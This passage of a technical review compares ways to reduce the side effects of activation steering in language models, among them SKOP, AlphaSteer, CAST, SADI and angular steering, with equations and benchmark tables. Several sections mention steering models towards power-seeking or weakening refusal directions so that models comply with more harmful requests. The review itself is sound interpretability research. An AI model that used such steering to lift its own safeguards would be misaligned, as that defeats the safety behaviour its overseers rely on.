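This makes the failure of the first projection more puzzling, because directions along which keys vary a lot also tend to have high energy in $\Sigma$. The two methods differ in the matrix they use, the amount they remove and the number of heads they correct. Applying the first projection only to SKOP's high-risk heads would help separate the effects of these differences. Correcting more heads with SKOP weakened steering only slightly, so the number of heads probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

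Luo and colleagues did not run the steered model while allowing only some changes in attention, which would test their explanation more directly. For example, they could reset the total weight on the focus tokens to its unsteered value but keep the steered proportions within each group. If the behaviour survived and utility recovered, their explanation would be much stronger.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports a related experiment in looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. The experiment copied whole attention patterns from a steered run into an unsteered one, while each run kept its own values. In the model Ouro, the steered patterns alone gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering and none without steering. In another model, they raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, while full steering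 reached 99.7%. The importance of attention patterns therefore varies between models, even with similar forms of steering. It also seems to vary with the behaviour and the steering site, since Cheng and colleagues found that refusal steering in the residual stream worked almost as well with the attention weights frozen.

### Attention as a measure of importance

SKOP assumes that tokens with a lot of attention are the ones the model needs. A common exception is the attention sink, an early token that receives a lot of attention from many heads although it carries no information about the input. This is often the beginning-of-text token, and the definition of focus tokens doesn't exclude it.

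*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) shows that taking attention away from the sink can accompany better performance. Das gave audio language models recordings of six people speaking in turn and asked the models to describe what one speaker talked about. Without intervention, they described the right speaker in 6% to 16% of trials. When he raised the attention scores of the chosen speaker's tokens in 100 heads and lowered those of the other speakers' tokens, this rose to over 90%. At the intervention strength where the effect levelled off, about four fifths of the attention gained by the chosen speaker's tokens came from the sink and the text of the prompt. By SKOP's definition, much of this could count as a harmful shift away from focus tokens.

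The opposite error is also possible. In the cake example from Bao and colleagues, steering moved the attention of three heads from the question to the beginning token. If that token was already a focus token, the total attention on focus tokens may have barely changed, even though the heads had almost stopped attending to the question.

Das also found that how much attention a head gives to the relevant speaker is a poor guide to whether its attention shifts with the question. He ranked heads by each measure, using the change in their attention to the audio for the second. The top 100 heads from each ranking had 69 in common in one model, 37 in another and 4 in a third.

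The sink might also explain why a few directions matter so much. In the energy threshold analysis on Gemma, removing two directions per head raised mean utility from 12.6% to 43.6%, compared with 57.0% without steering. If the sink's key is very different from the others, that difference would dominate $\Sigma$, and SKOP would mostly be keeping attention on the sink. This could still protect the model, since disturbing the sink might do harm. Repeating the calibration without the first token would show how much of the benefit depends on that token.

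### Calibration data and replication

SKOP needs examples of the abilities it should protect, and how well it works depends on which examples are used. Luo and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment on truthfulness with 4,000 prompts from one source at a time. Average utility was 52.4% with instructions, 51.1% with maths, 47.8% with physical reasoning and 42.7% with reading comprehension, compared with 55.5% for the mixture and 26.6% with no correction. So the method helps even with poorly matched data, but calibrating on reading comprehension alone left four times as much utility loss as the mixture. The number of examples mattered less, as 250 recovered much of the lost utility and more than about 1,000 added little.

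GSM8K appears in both the calibration mixture and the utility tests, which probably inflates the maths result. The single-source results are averages over all four tests, so they don't show how well SKOP protects maths when the calibration data contains none. The calibration also uses keys from an unsteered model. Steering the lower layers changes the keys in the layers above, so the directions SKOP removes there may become less accurate as steering strength increases.

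The evidence comes from two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The component tests and the long-text task use only the Llama model. No other group appears to have published a replication. A useful replication would calibrate without maths problems, use the full GSM8K test set, and recheck how strongly the uncorrected vector steers Gemma.

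## Correcting a steering vector in the residual stream

SKOP can correct one attention head without affecting the others because each head has its own query-space steering vector. In the residual stream, every later head and MLP receives the same vector, so correcting it for one head changes the input to all the rest. Luo and colleagues did not try to correct a residual-stream vector, but we can use the layer equations to estimate how hard that would be.

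### Counting the constraints

Suppose we add a vector $r$ to the residual stream after layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 query heads each. The vector then enters the queries of 512 later heads. Leaving normalisation aside for now, it shifts the queries of head $n$ by $\lambda r W_q^{(n)}$. To protect that head as SKOP does, we need this shift to have no component along each harmful direction $u$:

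$$r\, W_q^{(n)} u = r \cdot \left(W_q^{(n)} u\right) = 0$$

Each of these conditions is a linear constraint, which removes one dimension from the space of vectors we can choose. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, so eight independent constraints for each of the 512 heads would leave only the zero vector.

By default, SKOP removes 44 directions from each head it corrects in Gemma 2 9B, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. When Luo and colleagues steered Gemma towards power-seeking, removing 2 directions per head recovered about 70% of the lost utility, removing 8 recovered about 80%, and removing 44 recovered about 84%. SKOP also corrects only the riskiest 20% of heads. The table shows how many constraints these choices would require in Llama, and what share of the 4,096 dimensions those constraints would use if they were all independent.

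| Directions removed per head | All 512 heads | Riskiest 20% (102 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 (25%) | 204 (5%) |
| 8 | 4,096 (100%) | 816 (20%) |
| 44 | 22,528 (550%) | 4,488 (110%) |

With 816 constraints, a random vector would keep 89% of its length. A steering vector may keep less, because it works through the later components that respond to it, and an unusually large part of it may therefore lie along the directions we would have to remove. The numbers per head are only a rough guide, because Gemma's heads are twice as wide as Llama's.

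The constraints may overlap, which would make the task easier. Suppose the stream had three dimensions, and $r$ had to be at right angles to $(1, 0, 0)$ for one head and to $(1, 0.1, 0)$ for another. Satisfying both constraints exactly would rule out two of the three dimensions. But the two directions are almost the same, so removing one direction from $r$ would nearly satisfy both.

We can apply this idea to all the heads at once by combining their constraints in one matrix:

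$$A = \sum_n W_q^{(n)}\, \Sigma^{(n)} \left(W_q^{(n)}\right)^\top$$

Here $\Sigma^{(n)}$ is the matrix SKOP computes for head $n$, and $r A r^\top$ is proportional to the total mean squared change in the gaps between focus and tail scores. Removing the components of $r$ along the leading eigenvectors of $A$ would be the closest equivalent of SKOP in the residual stream. In the three-dimensional example, with equal weight on the two heads, the first eigenvector accounts for 99.8% of the energy.

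If the eigenvalues of $A$ fall quickly, a few hundred directions might be enough for the whole upper half of the model. Otherwise, the number of directions needed is a real obstacle. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how quickly the eigenvalues fall, although it would need little more than the calibration data SKOP already uses.

### What the count leaves out

Normalisation preserves the constraints because it divides the stream by a positive number, so if $r$ has no component along a direction before the division, it has none afterwards. But when steering lengthens the stream, normalisation also shrinks the original queries and keys, whichever directions are removed from $r$. Suppose steering makes every token's stream 10% longer, as would happen if the steering vector were at right angles to the stream and 46% as long. Every original attention score then shrinks by 17%.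 If one token scored 3 and two others scored 0, the first token's share of the attention would drop from 91% to 86%, even if $r$ satisfied every constraint exactly.

The constraints also cover only the direct contribution of $r$. Adding $r$ changes what the first MLP above the steered layer writes to the stream, and this change differs from token to token. Later heads receive both $r$ and these changes. In their refusal experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that removing the direct contribution to the values weakened steering 73% as much as blocking all changes to the values. A linear calculation may therefore capture most of the effect through the values. They didn't run the corresponding test for queries, so we don't know whether the same is true for the effect through the queries.

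Keys add more constraints because rotary embeddings prevent the key shift $rW_k$ from cancelling completely. Only the components of the shift that rotate quickly with position matter much, so keys add fewer constraints than they might.

We have no rule for deciding which changes to the values and MLPs are harmful. For attention, SKOP treats a change as harmful if it moves attention between focus and tail tokens. For the values, we can compute the fixed vector that each head would add to the stream, and we could choose $r$ to prevent any one of these vectors. But we can't tell from the equations which of them damage reasoning, and for refusal, they also produce much of the steering effect.

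Side effects on the MLPs are even harder to correct, because each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units, or about 229,000 across the upper half of the model. We can't choose a non-zero vector that leaves all of them unchanged, and a constraint that works at one token may not work at another. To correct the vector in practice, we would have to measure harm in the model's output instead of deriving it from each component.

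### Splitting the vector by its effects

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) takes this approach to a related problem. A CAA vector intended for some other behaviour can overlap with the directions that keep a model safe, which may make the model easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). The paper looks for a corrected vector that avoids this side effect but gives nearly the same output probabilities as the original on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour.

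The paper concludes that the safety cost can be separated from the intended effect. This is the closest existing case to a clean correction in the residual stream, and it counts against the general claim that a shared vector can't be corrected. However, the result concerns resistance to jailbreaks, and a vector corrected for safety could still make the model worse at maths or retrieval.

The paper also describes two obstacles that a correction for utility would probably share. First, the harmful part may be entangled with the useful part, and removing the known refusal directions doesn't fully restore safety because refusal depends on a larger subspace. Second, making a model safer tends to make it refuse more harmless requests, because refusals of harmful and harmless requests share part of their representation.

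*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits a composite steering vector into directions for separate concepts. Removing the directions related to rejection made the model comply with more harmful requests, so the split picks out parts that affect behaviour. The paper suggests that the same method could leave unwanted parts out of an intervention, but does not test this.

### Correcting answers instead of vectors

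Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, uses "corrected" in another sense. Liu tried to turn a model's wrong answers to medical questions into right ones, rather than remove side effects from a steering vector that already worked.

The study focused on questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts but got wrong in others after a long chain of reasoning. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed residual-stream steering on 1,273 questions, but none reliably changed accuracy. A control experiment with refusal did work, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the lack of effect.

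About 88% of the direction for these errors overlapped with a general direction separating wrong answers from right ones, and steering along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. This has some bearing on whether harm can be separated from steering, because if a behaviour's direction overlaps this much with the ones the model needs for its task, removing the harmful part also removes most of the steering.

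Liu reports almost no such overlap for refusal. This suggests that some vectors are much easier to correct than others, although two behaviours are too few to establish a pattern. The study doesn't include steering at attention heads, so it provides no evidence that heads would do better.

### Steering that vanishes on ordinary prompts

A more common approach leaves the steering vector unchanged and avoids using it where it would do harm. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *AlphaSteer*, a method meant to make a model refuse jailbreaks without refusing harmless questions or getting worse at maths.

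AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector $r$ with one that depends on the activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix $\Delta$ should give zero for ordinary prompts and the refusal vector $r$ for malicious ones. Sheng and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Collect activations from about 14,000 ordinary prompts and find the directions along which they have the least energy. The lowest 60% of directions approximate the null space, the set of directions that ordinary activations don't use.
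2. Build a projection $P$ that keeps only the part of an activation lying in those directions.
3. Use activations from 2,000 malicious prompts to fit a linear map from $Ph$ to $r$.

Suppose activations had three entries and the third was zero for ordinary prompts. A malicious prompt with activation $(2, 1, 2)$ could receive the full refusal vector because of its third entry, while an ordinary prompt with activation $(3, 1, 0)$ would receive nothing. A harmless but unusual prompt with activation $(2, 1, 0.4)$ would receive a fifth of the vector.

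The example shows how the method works in general. The regression has the same target $r$ for every malicious prompt, so its closed-form solution contains $r$ as a common factor:

$$\Delta h = (w \cdot h)\, r$$

where $w$ is a fixed vector. Although Sheng and colleagues describe $\Delta$ as a matrix that constructs a steering vector for each input, every vector it constructs lies along $r$. The method therefore works as a gradual switch for ordinary refusal steering.

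They tested it on seven kinds of jailbreak that did not appear in the training data. Utility is the average of four scores: compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous, quality of general answers, and accuracy on two sets of maths problems. The fixed-vector row gives the results for the same refusal vector without the switch.

| Method | Llama, attacks refused | Llama, utility | Qwen, attacks refused | Qwen, utility | Gemma, attacks refused | Gemma, utility |
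|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 67.1% | 20.6% | 77.6% | 24.7% | 63.8% |
| Fixed vector | 100% | 29.1% | 100% | 19.7% | 99.4% | 2.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 67.3% | 97.3% | 75.9% | 98.2% | 62.4% |

AlphaSteer preserves nearly all of the model's utility while still making it refuse most attacks. It also doesn't depend heavily on calibration with the right kind of ordinary prompt. After Sheng and colleagues removed all maths from the calibration data, accuracy on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, stayed at 84% in Llama and fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen. One reason is that ordinary prompts produce similar activations. In Llama, 1,638 of the 4,096 dimensions held between 96% and 99% of the energy in activations from ordinary test prompts.

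However, this is only a partial correction, because the projection acts on the activation and leaves $r$ unchanged. When steering is applied, the model receives the same vector with the same side effects. The results don't show them because responses to malicious prompts were checked only for refusal. Much of the damage that AlphaSteer prevents in Llama is the intended behaviour, refusal, applied to harmless prompts. With the fixed vector, Llama still solved 65% of GSM8K problems, compared with 81% without steering, but complied with only 4% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous.

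AlphaSteer wouldn't suit a behaviour that we want on ordinary prompts. If we want a model to write in a certain style while solving maths problems, for example, steering and reasoning have to work on the same input, but AlphaSteer would preserve the reasoning by switching the steering off. Luo and colleagues adapted its null-space projection for their first attempt at correcting queries, but applied it to the steering vector instead of the activation. This changed the vector itself and nearly eliminated the steering.

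The switch can also activate too weakly. On three versions of an attack that reverses parts of the text, AlphaSteer refused at most 15% of requests at a steering strength of 0.4 and at least 84% at 0.5. The attacks may have only partly activated the switch, so AlphaSteer needed a higher strength to refuse them.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) computes a separate steering strength for each token. It reports a better trade-off between steering and MMLU accuracy than AlphaSteer in three models. AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen2.5 7B, but Sheng and colleagues report a small loss for the same model on other tests. Both methods control how much steering each input receives rather than removing a harmful part from the vector.

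### Switching steering on and off

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) uses a simpler switch. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduces a second vector, the condition vector, which represents the kind of prompt that should trigger steering. CAST computes the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the condition vector, and adds the refusal vector to the residual stream only if the result falls on the chosen side of a threshold.

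*C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that the official implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. The implementation sets this condition by searching for the early layer, threshold and side of the threshold (above or below) that together best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

CAST doesn't change the vector, so its ability to limit side effects depends on that separation. In *PatchBench* (2026), the conditional and unconditional versions use the same refusal vector at the same strength, so a prompt that wrongly triggers the switch produces the full side effects.

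Sheng and colleagues found that with CAST, all three of their models scored 0% on both sets of maths problems. In Llama, the similarity values for most maths questions fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them. Different training data or another threshold might fix this error. But a fixed threshold doesn't protect a harmless prompt that falls on the wrong side, whereas AlphaSteer would at least steer a borderline prompt less.

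Bao and colleagues also restricted where the vector acts by steering only a few prompt tokens. They chose these positions in advance, whereas CAST tests the content of the prompt.

### Scaling and rotating activations

Semantics-adaptive dynamic intervention, or SADI, changes how the shift depends on the input. *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (2024) first computes a mean difference between positive and negative examples. It keeps the entries with the largest differences and records them in a mask $m$ of ones and zeros. While the model runs, SADI enlarges those entries of the current activation $x$:

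$$x' = x + \lambda\, (m \odot x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If $x = (2, -1, 0.5)$, the mask is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the strength is 1, the result is $(4, -1, 1)$. An entry close to zero barely changes, so the method adapts to the input. SADI discards part of the activation difference by an explicit rule, which keeps the entries that distinguish the behaviour most strongly. It would keep a high-ranking entry even if that entry were also essential for maths.

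Angular steering rotates an activation instead of adding to it. *Angular Steering* (2025) chooses a plane that contains the target direction and turns the part of the activation lying in that plane. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular directions of length one in the plane, and $h_P$ is the part of $h$ inside it, steering to an angle $\theta$ gives

$$h' = h - h_P + \lVert h_P \rVert \left(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2\right)$$

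If an activation's projection onto the plane is $(3, 4)$, the projection has length 5, and rotating it to $\theta = 0$ gives $(5, 0)$. Rotation by any angle moves the activation by at most 10, twice its length in the plane. *Selective Steering* (2026) develops the method further, preserving the activation's length and choosing which layers to steer.

*Angular Steering* argues that the rotation minimises interference because it leaves all directions outside the plane unchanged, but this overlooks what happens after the rotation. Ordinary addition changes only one direction in the stream but can still do severe damage, because every later query, key, value and MLP projection mixes that direction with others. A more convincing advantage of the rotation is that it limits the size of the change. This controls how strongly the method can steer, but doesn't identify which part of the change is harmful.

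Luo and colleagues tested all three methods, but applied only CAST to the residual stream. They applied SADI to the head outputs and angular steering to the normalised input to each attention block. The version of angular steering they used rotates an activation only when it already points partly towards the target direction. The behaviour score is again the mean for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility.

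| Method | Site | Llama, behaviour (1–4) | Llama, utility | Gemma, behaviour (1–4) | Gemma, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 1.83 | 59.6% | 1.58 | 57.0% |
| CAA | Residual stream | 2.46 | 20.3% | 2.38 | 21.7% |
| CAST | Residual stream | 2.08 | 38.9% | 1.80 | 37.6% |
| SADI | Head outputs | 2.43 | 45.4% | 2.13 | 41.8% |
| Angular steering | Attention input | 2.12 | 49.7% | 1.83 | 45.8% |
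| SKOP | Queries | 2.60 | 55.5% | 2.30 | 50.0% |

CAST did less damage than CAA but also steered much less. On Llama, it kept about 40% of CAA's gain in behaviour and still caused about half of CAA's loss in utility. Turning down CAA's strength might have worked just as well, but Luo and colleagues did not report that comparison. The large loss also means that CAST must have applied its steering vector on many of the unrelated tasks.

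On Llama, SADI steered almost as strongly as CAA and kept more than twice as much utility. This shows that a method without SKOP's projection can improve the trade-off considerably. But SADI differs from CAA in where it steers, which entries it changes and how the change depends on the input, so we can't attribute the improvement to any one of these. Testing a version that scales entries of the residual stream, at the same behaviour score, would show whether the method also helps there.

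### Training the model to tolerate the vector

An older approach changes the model. In *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), the researchers trained a model to give nearly the same output whether or not a steering vector was present. The training objective was to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{model with } v \,\big\|\, \text{original model}\big)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of output probabilities. They drew a random steering vector $v$ for each small batch of training text and varied its strength. On some batches they used no vector, to help the model keep its normal abilities when nobody was steering it. They trained a small set of added weights by a method called LoRA instead of retraining the whole network.

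The approach depends on the model learning to ignore the vector on ordinary text while still responding to it elsewhere. In theory, a model that learned to ignore the vector perfectly would also lose the intended effect of steering. The paper discusses this problem but reports that it did not arise in practice.

Training the components that receive the steering vector means that no single vector has to satisfy the constraints from all 512 heads. But it requires changing the weights, which activation steering normally avoids. It also leaves the vector unchanged, so the same vector could still be harmful in the original model.

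### Correcting the queries separately

We could also keep the residual-stream vector and undo its effect only where it causes harmful rerouting. At a risky head, let $q_i$ be the query without steering, $\tilde q_i$ the query after residual-stream steering, and $U$ the matrix of directions that SKOP would remove. The head would then use

$$\tilde q_i - UU^\top\left(\tilde q_i - q_i\right)$$

Correcting each head's query separately removes the harmful part of the query change and leaves the changes to values and MLPs in place. The corrections also don't have to share the 4,096 dimensions of the stream, because each one applies only to its own head's query. If 102 heads needed correcting, we could remove 44 directions from each head's query without removing any of the residual-stream vector.

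Finding $q_i$ exactly requires a second, unsteered run on the same text, which roughly doubles the computation. A cheaper version would subtract only the direct contribution of $r$. If $\tilde\rho_i$ is the size of the steered stream at that token, the amount to subtract is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\tilde\rho_i}\, UU^\top r_q, \qquad r_q = rW_q$$

We could compute $UU^\top r_q$ in advance for each head, and the model already computes $\tilde\rho_i$ when it normalises. The version that needs less compute would miss any change that earlier steered layers make to the query, and neither version corrects the keys.

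No published study appears to have tested either version. In the closest experiment, Cheng and colleagues froze the attention weights while steering refusal, and this weakened the steering only slightly. Freezing is a less selective correction because it blocks useful changes in attention along with harmful ones.

Adding utility tests to that experiment would show whether freezing the attention weights restores the utility that CAA loses. If it restored most of that utility, correcting the queries at risky heads would be a promising next step, but if it restored little, a correction confined to attention would be unlikely to help.
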